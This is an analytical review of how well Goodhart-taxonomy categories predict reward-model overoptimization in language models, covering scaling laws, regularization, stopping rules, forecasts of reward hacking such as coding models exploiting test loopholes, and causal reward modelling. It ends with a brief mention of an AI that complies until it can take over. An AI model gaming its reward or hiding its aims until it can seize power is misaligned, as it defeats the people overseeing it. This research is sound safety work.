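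A single question cannot test the theorem, which applies to averages over many draws. Gao and colleagues give the winning answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-10 produced "A sponge", with a true score of 0.48. Best-of-100 produced a description of a tornado, with a much higher proxy score but a true score of −0.34. By 30,000 samples the winner was a pothole, with a true score of 0.55.

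For reinforcement learning, the test is harder to interpret even with averages, because training does more than reweight answers by their proxy score. The policy may also drift in ways that lower the true score for reasons unrelated to noise in the proxy.

### Weak, strong and benign Goodhart

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) reached similar results in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* by studying how well the proxy and the goal correlate within the top fraction of options by proxy score as that fraction shrinks. They called Goodhart's law weak where further optimization becomes useless and strong where it becomes harmful.

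When V and X are normal, the correlation among the top options tends to zero, but extremely slowly. With exponential error and a goal limited to values between 0 and 1, the true value rises and then plateaus. With the same goal and a power-law error (one whose tail shrinks like a power of its size), the true value rises, falls sharply and returns to its unoptimized level. El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough warning from the power-law case. With a correlation of 0.9 between the proxy and the goal, selecting more strictly than about the top half may already be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

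For log-normal error, their numerical calculations suggest that the true value rises, falls and then rises again. They question how reliable these calculations are. Log-normal error is heavy-tailed, so if the second rise is real, the theorem in *Catastrophic Goodhart* implies that another fall follows it.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) dropped the assumption of independence and redefined the terms. Goodhart's law is now benign if the correlation among selected options vanishes but the true value still goes to its maximum. It is weak if the true value stays short of its maximum, and strong if the true value goes to its minimum. A return to the starting level, which counted as strong in 2024, is usually weak under the 2025 definitions.

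Their normal case makes the null hypothesis stronger. Let c be the covariance of V and X. The slope is then

(Var(V) + c) / (Var(V) + Var(X) + 2c).

If V has variance 4 and X has variance 1, the slope is 0.8 when c is 0, about 0.71 when c is 1, and exactly 1 when c is −1. Dependence changes the slope but keeps the line straight. The slope is negative only if the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated, and nobody would choose such a proxy. So if V and X are jointly normal and selecting for the proxy improves the goal at first, selecting harder will keep improving it. A rise followed by a fall therefore rules out joint normality, whether or not V and X are independent. The inference that Gao and colleagues drew did not require independence as long as joint normality held.

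When the error is heavy-tailed and depends on the true value V, selection can push V below its average. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, V has an average of 1 and a minimum of 0, and large errors tend to occur where V is small. Selection drives V toward 0, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter, the reverse of what happens with independent error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had earlier constructed a case in which the expected true value falls without limit. Their error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of V, but its tails are heaviest where V is lowest.

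### The objection that independence is unrealistic

These examples matter because independence is hard to defend for reward models. The same features of an answer can affect both its quality and the reward model's error. If a reward model overrates long answers and padding also makes them worse, large errors will occur mostly among poor answers. Kwa and colleagues assumed independence to isolate the regressional effect, but they say that real reward models seem to violate it.

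Independence is hard to replace with a milder condition. A counterexample from Kwa and colleagues shows that it is not enough for the error to be light-tailed and average zero at every level of V. Let V be standard normal, and let the error be normal with a variance of 4 when V is between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. This proxy is perfect for the best answers, but very high scores come almost entirely from the noisy middle, so the expected true value stays bounded. (They give its limit as 0, but it should be 1, because selection still favors the top of the noisy range.) If the same error applied everywhere, the expected true value would grow without limit, so making the proxy more accurate for good answers has made strong selection much less useful.

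The objection also affects what the category can predict, because writing U = V + X only defines X and rules nothing out. The predictions come from assumptions about X. If the error is independent, the expected true value can't fall below its starting level, and if the error is also log-concave, the expected true value can't fall at all. Without such assumptions, it could follow almost any path, and the label "regressional" would still apply.

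### What the category added to older statistics

*Goodhart Taxonomy* presents regression to the mean and the optimizer's curse, both older ideas, as instances of regressional Goodhart. Regression to the mean is the tendency of cases with extreme scores to be less extreme when measured again. Smith and Winkler described the optimizer's curse in decision analysis in 2006. Someone who picks the alternative with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased, because estimates that came out too high are more likely to be picked. The usual remedy is to shrink each estimate toward the average, and when V and X are normal, the right factor is the slope above, Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)). Psychologists who design tests call this ratio reliability.

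A statistician who had never heard of Goodhart's law could thus have written down the null hypothesis of 2022. Gao and colleagues prove the normal case using standard properties of the normal distribution. The taxonomy helped by listing noise alongside three other mechanisms, so that ruling out ordinary noise suggested where to look next. It also gave Kwa and colleagues a well-defined special case to work on. Their theorem for light-tailed errors generalizes a consequence of what they call the "Regressional Goodhart Identity" in the 2022 paper. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found the same dependence on tails without using the category, and they cite the taxonomy only as an attempt to distinguish the law's root causes.

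Aouad and colleagues show how far one can get with noisy selection and no taxonomy. In their model, answers have normally distributed true values, and the optimizer learns about them only through M pairwise comparisons. The best of n independent normal draws exceeds the average by roughly the standard deviation times √(2 log n). A budget of K nats allows a choice among roughly e^K answers, while M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and provide no information about the rest. Whichever limit is tighter determines the achievable gain, which therefore grows like

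√min(log M, K).

They tested the data part of this law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest true score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples. With accurate labels, a straight line in √log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in that score (R²). For the smallest proxy, it explained 99.2%, against 80% for a line in √M and 57% for a line in M. A line in log M explained 99.0%, almost as much as the predicted form, but √log M fit better for the two larger proxies. When label noise reversed about a third of the comparisons, R² for the √log M line dropped to about 95% or 96%.

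This fully qualifies as a quantitative prediction because the formula came from a theory of selection under limited information rather than from trying out curves. Up to fitted constants, it predicts how high the peak will be as the amount of data grows, but not how the true score falls after the peak.

### Whether noise belongs under Goodhart's law

Some critics would remove the category. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post, points out that if taller people are better at basketball across the whole range of heights, then height is as good a measure after selection as before. On this view, regressional Goodhart is the unavoidable loss from using an imperfect measure, and the law's name should apply only to failures beyond that loss. Manheim replied that his later work conceded or addressed many of the post's points, but he did not answer this one directly.

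Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the statistical relationship between proxy and goal, so the disagreement depends on how that relationship is measured. In the example with standard deviations of 2 and 1, the relationship weakens if measured by correlation, which is 0.89 between U and V among all options but only about 0.53 among the top 1% by proxy score. But the slope is 0.8 in both groups, so each additional point of proxy score still brings the same expected gain in the goal. The post mentions the drop in correlation but expresses doubt that Garrabrant had it in mind. Majka and El-Mhamdi's "benign" label describes this combination, in which the proxy becomes less informative about the remaining options but selecting on it continues to improve the goal.

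## Extremal Goodhart: turning points and regularization

Ordinary noise in a proxy cannot make the true score fall, so something else must explain the decline. Garrabrant's 2017 account of extremal Goodhart already gave an explanation, using a small mathematical example in which the true value rises with selection and then falls.

### A normal distribution cut off at a circle

Suppose U and V are normally distributed and positively correlated, but no option can lie outside a circle around the average. The optimizer draws some number of options and keeps the one with the highest U. With few draws, a higher U usually comes with a higher V because the two are correlated. But if the optimizer draws enough options, it finds one near the point of the circle where U is largest, and V is zero at that point.

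Garrabrant gave no numbers, but they are easy to supply. Let U and V have a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and let the circle have a radius of 5. Among options with U = u, V is then normal with a mean of 0.8u and a standard deviation of 0.6, except that the circle removes any value beyond ±√(25 − u²). This gives the following averages:

| U | Average V |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 |
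| 2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2.4 |
| 3.7 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 2.6 |
| 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 4.9 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0 |

The peak comes at about U = 3.7, shortly before the line V = 0.8U crosses the circle at U = 3.9. Best-of-n reaches it with roughly 10,000 samples, or 8 nats. V then falls slowly. Best-of-1,000,000 still has an average V of about 2.4, and pushing V below 1 takes trillions of samples.

The example therefore predicts a single peak, which is what the 2022 experiment found. It cannot predict where the peak occurs for a real reward model, because that depends on the radius. With a radius of 4, best-of-n peaks at fewer than a thousand samples, and with a radius of 6 it peaks at about 300,000. The 2017 post offers no way to measure the corresponding boundary for a language model's answers.

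Even the curve's shape depends on the boundary. If a square with sides of 10 replaces the circle, V rises to about 3.9 without ever turning down. Heavy-tailed noise can also produce a single peak, so that shape is not unique to extremal Goodhart. In the circle example, as with independent noise, the true value falls back to its starting level but not below it.

The measured curves also bend earlier than the curve in the circle example. Halfway to the peak on the d scale, the circle example has reached best-of-20, and V is still almost exactly what it would be without the circle. At the same relative point, the β term in the 2022 best-of-n formula has already removed a quarter of the gain that the α term alone would give. Someone who took the example literally would have expected a nearly straight rise and a late turn.

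### The two subtypes and the shapes they imply

Manheim and Garrabrant's first subtype of extremal Goodhart is model insufficiency, in which the optimizer has learned too crude a model. Their example from machine learning is a polynomial fitted with too few terms because the higher-degree terms were small in the data.

Suppose the true relationship is V = U − 0.05U², but all the observations have U between 0 and 2. The squared term never exceeds 0.2 in that range, so V = U looks like a good approximation. But V peaks at 5 when U is 10, and returns to zero when U is 20. The best-of-n formula has the same form, with d in place of U. With a higher power in place of the square, the curve would stay nearly straight for longer and then fall faster.

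In the second subtype, a change in regime, the relationship itself differs on the two sides of a boundary. For example, an anemometer may read too low in winds beyond its design limit, so the usual link between measured wind speed and damage fails there. The relationship between wind speed and height also changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, however well somebody has learned it below. In the letters used here, their equation is

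V = U + x if U ≤ a, and V = U + y if U > a.

With a = 10, x = 0 and y = −4, the true value climbs to 10, drops immediately to 6, and then climbs again, passing its old maximum at U = 14. Taken literally, the equation predicts a sudden drop followed by a recovery, so somebody well past the boundary should optimize harder.

Extremal Goodhart can therefore produce either a smooth hump or a jagged step, and predicting which one requires specifying the subtype. Gao and colleagues did not specify one, but their example of an out-of-distribution failure is a reward model that learns that longer answers are always better, because they were better in its training data. This resembles model insufficiency, which is consistent with a smooth curve.

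Averaging can also hide sudden drops in the true score. If each of a thousand prompts has a sudden drop at its own boundary, and the boundaries are spread evenly over a range of distances, the average true score will decline smoothly over that range. The 2022 curves are averages over many prompts, so they do not rule out changes of regime within individual prompts.

### Smooth decline and sudden transitions

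Demski and Garrabrant (2019) went further in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems in the theory of agents that are part of their own environment. They wrote that extremal Goodhart involves "a sharp change in behavior as the system is scaled up", often with little or no warning. Weak optimization may not reveal the problem at all, so they inferred that it is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart. They also expected regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial effects to appear in roughly that order as optimization gets stronger.

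The 2022 curves do not fit this description well. The true score declined smoothly, and the fitted coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. Data up to 6 nats were enough to predict the scores at 10 nats, so there was plenty of warning. If the β term mostly reflects extremal effects, those effects were visible at low levels of optimization, where Demski and Garrabrant thought they might be invisible. Their words "often" and "may" leave room for exceptions, but the first careful measurement found the opposite of what they described.

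Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found something closer to a sharp change. They trained agents on nine flawed proxies in four simulated environments (road traffic, a pandemic, blood glucose control and an Atari game). They mainly varied the size of the agent's neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and for four of those five it fell suddenly as the agent's behavior changed. Pan and colleagues call these sudden falls phase transitions.

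In one traffic task, the true goal was a short average commute and the proxy was a high average speed. Smaller networks merged their cars onto the highway, which slowed the other vehicles slightly. Larger networks stopped the cars on the ramp. Highway traffic then flowed freely and the average speed rose, but the average commute became much longer because the stopped cars remained stuck.

These results are compatible with the 2022 curves because the horizontal axes differ. Pan and colleagues mostly compared finished agents of different sizes, while Gao and colleagues followed one policy as it moved away from its starting point. The phrase "as the system is scaled up" fits the first comparison better. Gao and colleagues saw no such jump when they compared two policy sizes, but two sizes are too few to find a threshold. Pan and colleagues also varied training time in the Atari game, where the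 true reward improved along with the proxy at first and fell later.

The phase transitions do not confirm the category either. Pan and colleagues do not cite the Goodhart taxonomy, and they sort their proxies by whether the designer gave the right considerations the wrong weights, measured a different quantity, or monitored too small an area. They also tested whether an agent's distance from a trusted policy could reveal that it had gone wrong, as it might if failure comes from unfamiliar behavior. One such measure scored 89% on one traffic task and 45% on the pandemic task, where guessing would score 50%.

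The true score can fall much more steeply on one subject than on another, even with the same method. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports training runs in which the proxy was a score on a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. On medical questions, the true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell to about 28%, while the proxy climbed to 72%. On science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. The extremal category gives no basis for predicting which subject would have the steeper fall.

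### Whether staying close to the start helps

The 2017 post recommended two remedies for extremal Goodhart, quantilization and regularization. Both aim for a high proxy value, but not so high that it leads to unfamiliar cases. If unfamiliar cases cause the fall in the true score, a method that avoids them should prevent the fall.

A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction f of a trusted distribution, such as the top 1% of an unoptimized model's answers. Demski and Garrabrant show that if the proxy's average error over the trusted distribution is at most c, the quantilizer overestimates its choices by at most c/f on average. In the worst case, all of the error is in the top fraction. This bound can be computed before optimizing, but it is very loose. With an average error of 0.5 and f equal to one in a thousand, it allows an average overestimate of 500. In the 2022 experiment, the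 gap between proxy and true score grew far more slowly than the number of samples, so such a bound would not have located the peak.

Regularization adds a penalty to the objective. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers usually subtract from the proxy score a multiple of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. Gao and colleagues tried several strengths of this penalty with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. The penalty made training settle at a smaller KL divergence but didn't change the true score at a given KL divergence, so they describe its effect as "akin to early stopping". It did raise the proxy score at a given KL divergence, which widened the gap between the two scores. They warn that the result might be sensitive to training settings.

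This supports the 2017 recommendation in a weak sense. Stopping optimization before the peak avoids the fall in true score, whether a penalty or an engineer stops it. But the penalty did not lead to better policies than stopping would have, and it does not identify where the peak is. It has to be strong enough to keep the policy from going past the peak, but not so strong that the policy gives up true score.

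Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, derived a penalty with a guarantee. They start from a base policy under which proxy and true reward have a positive correlation r, and they count it as reward hacking when optimization takes the true reward below the base policy's level. This is close to the extremal category in substance, because the correlation holds for familiar behavior and may break down elsewhere. Let ΔU and ΔV be the optimized policy's gains over the base policy, each in standard deviations under the base policy. They prove that

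ΔV ≥ (ΔU − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which is the ratio of each outcome's new probability to its old one, averaged over the outcomes that the new policy produces, minus 1. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so a huge increase in a rare outcome's probability raises it far less. The policy described earlier, which exploits heavy-tailed errors, has a KL divergence of only about 0.15 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000.

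The inequality gives numerical bounds in advance. For best-of-n on a single prompt, the chi-squared divergence is n²/(2n − 1) − 1. If proxy scores are normal and their correlation r with true reward is 0.8, the guaranteed gain in true reward is 0.27 standard deviations for best-of-2 and 0.45 for best-of-5. It then shrinks, and beyond 21 samples the inequality guarantees no gain. The turning point in the guarantee depends only on r, which can be measured before optimizing. The guarantee is conservative, though. If the true reward and the proxy were jointly normal, the actual gain would keep rising however many samples were drawn.

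Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty in a language model, three realistic simulations and a simple grid world. They measured distance by how often a policy reaches each situation rather than by which actions it chooses there. The two measures are equivalent for single chatbot answers, but they differ in settings such as the glucose simulation, where small changes in dosing led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. With each penalty at its best setting, the usual KL penalty on actions did not improve on the base policy in that simulation, while their chi-squared penalty cut the base policy's loss by about a third.

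For the language model, the base policy had a true reward of 16.37, and optimization with no penalty reduced it to 9.16. The KL penalty gave 16.81 and the chi-squared penalty 16.94, a gap well within the KL result's variation between random seeds. So regularization prevented a large loss, but the choice of divergence mattered much less. These results compare finished policies, so they do not show whether the chi-squared penalty gives a better true score than early stopping at the same distance.

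### Theories that predict a turn without the category

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) derives a rise and then a fall in true value when a system optimizes an incomplete proxy. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world, the proxy covers only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. In the paper's example, a system recommends content, and the true value V is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The proxy includes only the first two, and the squares of all four attributes can add up to at most 100.

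Suppose that the two measured attributes start at 1 and the two others at 7, so V is 16. As the optimizer shifts resources toward the measured attributes, V rises until all four stand at 5 and V is 20. After that, V falls because the unmeasured attributes lose more than the measured ones gain. When all resources go to the measured attributes, those stand at about 7.1 and the others at 0, so V is about 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

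The mechanism is much like Garrabrant's circle, where an option with the largest possible U leaves no room for V. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that optimizing any fixed proxy that omits an attribute eventually makes things arbitrarily bad if two conditions hold: any sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or undesirable, and the omitted attribute can fall far enough. Their model gives the location of the peak, but calculating it requires knowing the complete true goal, which would make the proxy unnecessary.

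Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell mention the Goodhart taxonomy among related work but do not use it in their proofs. Gao and colleagues compare their extremal explanation to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model and note that its toy curves look very similar to their own. A theory of omitted attributes had therefore produced curves of this shape before the 2022 measurements.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the turn geometrically. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. With finitely many situations and actions, the possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and any reward function is a direction in that space. An optimizer moves in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if the angle between the two rewards is below 90 degrees. When the optimizer reaches a face, it has to continue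 along it, and the new direction may lower the true reward while still raising the proxy.

A hiker who wants to go north-northeast but is scored only on distance east would have the same problem. Walking due east brings some progress toward the real goal. If the hiker then meets a fence running southeast and follows it, the score keeps growing, but more slowly, and the hiker moves away from the goal.

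The slower growth is the basis of a stopping rule. If θ is the largest angle that the designer thinks possible between proxy and true reward, optimization should stop once the proxy gains less per unit of distance than sin θ times its maximum rate. For an angle of 30 degrees, the threshold is half the maximum rate. In the hiker's case the angle is 67.5 degrees, so the threshold is 92% of the maximum rate. Following the fence yields only 71%, so the hiker should stop at the fence. The rule does not require measuring the true reward during training, but it does require a correct upper limit on the angle. If the limit is too low, the rule may offer no protection.

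Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 experiments in small artificial environments, and in 19.3% of them the true reward peaked and then fell. This drop was less likely when the angle was small. Their stopping rule, given the correct angle, prevented the drop in every case. However, it gave up 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any possible true reward within the permitted angle might begin to fall.

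### Forecasts of the onset

More recent work tries to forecast overoptimization for particular systems. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* introduced HedgeTune, an algorithm that finds the number of samples at which best-of-n gives the highest true reward. HedgeTune needs answers with both proxy and true scores, so it locates the peak from measurements of true reward rather than from a theory of why the proxy fails.

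*CriticHack* (2026) predicts, before training, which outcomes will become more common when a robot learns from a visual reward model. It uses the known result that the best policy under a KL penalty of strength λ multiplies the original probability of each outcome by exp(U/λ), where U is the outcome's proxy score, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If λ is 0.5 and one outcome scores 2 points higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. The prediction requires only the original policy and the proxy scores, and it covers failures that the reward model scores as successes.

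In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) forecast when a coding model will start to exploit loopholes in its tests. They define the onset as the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts exploit a loophole. For each prompt, their simulator tracks the probabilities of a correct solution, a hack and any other outcome. It learns from earlier runs how the outcomes at one step change these probabilities at the next. It has no terms for noise, unfamiliar conditions, causes or adversaries.

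They fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to forecast eight untried training recipes for a 4-billion-parameter model. The forecast of the median onset was off by 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five actual runs of the same recipe, which vary a lot by chance. The forecasts also ranked the recipes well, with a rank correlation of 0.85. The initial rate of hacking alone predicted onset poorly, since some policies that hacked more at first took longer to reach the threshold.

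These are quantitative predictions of the highest grade, but they predict a different event from the peak of the true score. They depend on reference runs with the same prompts in the same environment, so they would probably miss a loophole that no earlier run had found. Deng and colleagues used the forecasts to choose among orderings of the same training problems, and found orderings that let the model train 96.6% longer before hacking took over.

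## Causal Goodhart: selecting versus intervening

Garrabrant's 2017 post includes a test that distinguishes causal Goodhart from the other categories. The effect should disappear when the optimizer only samples cases until one has a high proxy value, and appear when the optimizer acts to raise the proxy. Anyone who uses the category should therefore accept the result of an experiment that reaches the same proxy value once by sampling and once by acting, then compares the true values. If they are equal, causal Goodhart is absent.

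Garrabrant gave eating caviar to become rich as an example of causal Goodhart, but admitted to having no good example from AI. Garrabrant thought that most AI systems did not act in environments where the problem could arise, and that those that did could easily avoid it.

### The three cases from 2018

Manheim and Garrabrant divide causal Goodhart into three cases by where someone intervenes. A shared cause intervention changes something that affects both the goal and the proxy. For example, a teacher who trains general test-taking skills raises pupils' scores on two correlated tests. An intermediary intervention changes a link in the causal chain from the goal to the proxy. If understanding normally leads to good written answers, and good answers to high marks, a teacher could change the answers directly by having pupils memorize model answers. Metric manipulation sets the proxy directly,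 as when a teacher alters the grades.

Answer length provides a worked example. Suppose that thoroughness varies between answers with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Length, U, and quality, V, each equal thoroughness plus independent noise with a variance of 1, and everything is normally distributed. Length and quality then have a correlation of 0.5, although neither affects the other. There are several ways to get answers with a length of 2:

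| Method | Average quality |
|---|---|
| Sample until an answer has a length of 2 | 1 |
| Pad average answers (metric manipulation) | 0 |
| Raise thoroughness to 2 (shared cause) | 2 |

Padding meets Garrabrant's test, since sampling improves quality and padding does not. But raising thoroughness improves quality more than sampling does. This intervention counts as a Goodhart effect only because Manheim and Garrabrant look at the relationship between proxy and goal. Among equally thorough answers, length and quality are uncorrelated, so picking the longest brings no further gain. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that the overall outcome need not be worse than without optimization. Intervening can therefore produce a higher or lower true value than sampling, and even predicting the direction requires specifying the case beforehand.

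### How the 2022 paper changed the definition

Gao and colleagues also used answer length as their example, but they describe causal Goodhart as "a generalization of regressional Goodhart". In their account, length correlates with quality because both have a common cause, such as informativeness. The reward model learns to reward length, and selecting answers by its score produces longer answers that are no better. They expected this effect to look much like regressional Goodhart in their experiments.

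This conflicts with the taxonomy they cite. Manheim and Garrabrant conclude that selecting on a proxy without noticing that it shares a cause with the goal can worsen regressional or extremal effects but cannot produce causal ones, which require an intervention. In the worked example, selecting longer answers improves quality by half a point per unit of length, and the shortfall is ordinary regressional Goodhart. The claim that longer answers are no better holds when answers are padded, but then quality stays flat as length increases, whereas under regressional Goodhart it would keep rising.

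Gao and colleagues seem to have used "causal Goodhart" to mean reliance on a misleading feature, however the optimizer exploits it. They also call it closely related to "observational overfitting", in which agents learn to rely on irrelevant features of what they observe. That also need not involve an intervention.

The change made the category much harder to test. Under the 2017 definition, finding equal true values from sampling and acting would count against causal Goodhart. Under the 2022 definition, causal Goodhart should look like regressional Goodhart, so a curve that fits one also fits the other. The example does not help to identify the category either, because Gao and colleagues also use answer length to illustrate extremal Goodhart. They report that optimized policies in other experiments wrote very long answers where short ones would have been better, which would fit either label.

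### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning as a test

The 2022 experiment used best-of-n, which only selects, and reinforcement learning, which changes the policy. These look like the two halves of Garrabrant's test. If causal Goodhart were occurring, reinforcement learning should give a lower true score than best-of-n at the same proxy score.

Gao and colleagues compared the methods in this way, though without mentioning causal Goodhart. They expected that the two might apply optimization very differently, and wanted to know whether overoptimization would differ too. The two true-score curves looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score than when plotted against KL divergence. As causal Goodhart would predict, reinforcement learning at first needed a larger increase in proxy score to match the true score of best-of-n. But its true score then peaked higher than that of best-of-n,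 which causal Goodhart would not predict.

Neither result is conclusive, because reinforcement learning may not be an intervention in the causal Goodhart sense. The best policy under a KL penalty only reweights the original policy's answers by their proxy scores, which is a form of selection. For any given prompt and proxy score, it keeps the original proportions of good and bad answers, as best-of-n does.

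The two methods can even produce nearly the same policy. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that best-of-n and the best policy under a KL constraint become equivalent in the limit, under strong assumptions about how the model generates text. In experiments with random distributions over more than 1,000 outcomes, the KL divergence between the two never exceeded 0.01 for n up to 1,000. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) notes that the equivalence result also assumes access to the optimal reward, whereas overoptimization arises from a flawed one.

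Aouad and colleagues likewise found that their scaling law fitted best-of-n and an idealized form of reinforcement learning almost equally well. But both methods reweighted the same 8,192 answers per prompt, so the comparison was between two kinds of selection. The researchers left training actual policies to future work.

Actual training can depart from this ideal. Gao and colleagues ran PPO mostly without a KL penalty, and each step updated the policy from the previous step. The policy could therefore drift far enough to produce unfamiliar answers, and extremal Goodhart could then lower the true score. Two methods with the same average proxy score can also have different average true scores because one produces more answers with extreme scores.

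A sharper test would compare the true scores of answers from the original and trained policies that have the same prompt and proxy score. Equal averages would mean that training had only selected among the original policy's answers. A lower average for the trained policy would mean that training had raised proxy scores in some other way, although unfamiliar answers could still explain the gap. Gao and colleagues could have made this comparison wherever the two policies' proxy scores overlapped, but their paper doesn't report it.

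### What happens when researchers change only the length

Researchers can also intervene on the answers themselves. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) measured how changing only one attribute of an answer affects a reward model's score. Long answers may differ from short ones in more than length, so comparing their average scores may not isolate the effect of length. The researchers instead asked GPT-4o to make each answer longer or shorter without changing anything else.

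GPT-4o changed more than the length, also correcting typos and tidying the prose. Reber and colleagues therefore had it rewrite every answer a second time, back to the original length category, and compared the two rewrites, since GPT-4o had tidied both. In one of their examples, most of the increase in score came from changes other than length. A short answer about video games scored 0.117, the longer rewrite scored 0.155, and the second rewrite, which was short again, scored 0.147.

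To check the method, Reber and colleagues added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. The simple comparison and the single rewrite both wrongly indicated that starting with a vowel lowered the score, and the error grew with the number of typos. The double rewrite correctly showed almost no effect. On leading reward models, it gave much smaller estimates of the effect of length than the simple comparison did. They concluded that the "length bias" reported for reward models may be mainly an artifact of how people had measured it.

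Their results concern only the proxy, whereas causal Goodhart also requires that the intervention fail to raise the true goal. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used the double-rewrite method to exaggerate five features of answers (length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness) and collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per feature. Models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. Across the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and winning the comparison averaged +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people. Adding these features therefore tended to raise the proxy and slightly lower the goal.

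Bharadwaj and colleagues also came close to running Garrabrant's test. They measured how strongly each feature correlated with human choices in 2,500 ordinary training pairs, which corresponds to sampling, and in the rewritten pairs, which corresponds to intervening. If a feature is correlated with quality only through a common cause, its correlation with human choices should weaken in the rewritten pairs. It did for jargon, but it hardly changed for length, sycophancy and vagueness, and it became substantially stronger for list formatting. The prompts and judges differed between the two sets, and Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that people notice a feature more when it is isolated. Still, the comparison does not show the drop for length that the 2022 example suggests.

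### Causal reward models

Other researchers have tried to build reward models that ignore such features. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) divides these attempts into those that weaken the influence of misleading features and those that strengthen the influence of relevant ones.

To reduce the influence of misleading features on a reward model, Bharadwaj and colleagues added those features to answers people had rejected and trained the model to keep rejecting them. The model's average disagreement with human majorities fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness but only 3.4 for length, and rose slightly for list formatting and sycophancy.

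In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) sorted answers into bins by length and penalized the reward model when its scores were distributed differently across bins. They did not intervene on length because they considered it very hard to produce a 50-word counterpart of a 100-word answer. Policies trained with PPO against the resulting models won more comparisons than policies trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. The paper reports this result as curves rather than a single effect size.

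Their clearest number comes from a test of sycophancy, in which they attached "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer in 80% of training pairs and to the rejected answer in the other 20%. After training with an ordinary reward model, for 92.67% of test prompts, all 50 sampled answers contained the phrase. Applying the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers reduced this to 19.78%, compared with 62.64% when the penalty was applied to all answers together.

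If length and quality share a cause, the penalty removes real information about quality. In the worked example, a perfect measure of quality would have a correlation of 0.5 with length, so scores forced to be independent of length could not match it. Independence is therefore not necessary for a reward model that ignores length when a common cause links length to quality, although Wang and colleagues describe it as a necessary condition.

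*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) instead makes the reward model more sensitive to relevant features, by training it on answers in which one relevant attribute has changed. Its theoretical analysis assumes that relevant features do not cause misleading ones. The 2022 example violates this assumption, because informativeness is relevant to quality and also makes answers longer.

Two more papers study length without changing it. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fits a curve to the relationship between length and reward and uses it to correct the scores. The curve is nonlinear, so subtracting a fixed amount per word would not remove the bias. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates relevant from irrelevant features inside the reward model and reports that scores then depend much less on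 length. Its evidence is a plot of average reward against the length of existing answers, the kind Reber and colleagues found misleading.

The methods come from causal inference, the branch of statistics that separates the effect of an action from a mere association. Wang and colleagues take their central concept, counterfactual invariance, from a 2021 paper by Victor Veitch and others. Veitch also co-wrote *RATE*. Neither Reber and colleagues nor Bharadwaj and colleagues cite the Goodhart taxonomy.

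A simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) nevertheless has the same structure as the 2022 example. A hidden variable affects both the quality of an answer and its length, and the reward model's inputs are length and a noisy measure of quality. The model learns to give length a positive weight, so padding an answer raises its score without improving its quality. If the weight is 0.3, for example, two extra units of length add 0.6 to the score. A causal version of the reward model gives length a weight of about zero, so padding barely changes the score.

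The ordinary model's weight on length is useful when nobody has padded the answers, because length then provides extra information about quality. Garrabrant's distinction therefore implies that removing the weight should make best-of-n slightly worse, since it selects among such answers, but improve reinforcement learning, where the weight rewards padding. Wang and colleagues trained their policies with PPO and did not measure whether best-of-n got worse, so they tested only the prediction about reinforcement learning.

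## Adversarial Goodhart: whether it was ever made measurable

Garrabrant gave a test for causal Goodhart but none for adversarial Goodhart. In the 2017 account, a second agent has its own goal, W, which is naturally opposed to the true goal, V, because both depend on the same resources. If someone optimizes a proxy, U, the agent has a reason to make high values of U coincide with high values of W instead of V. One of Garrabrant's examples is an AI system that does what people want only until it has enough power to take over.

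### Who counts as the adversary

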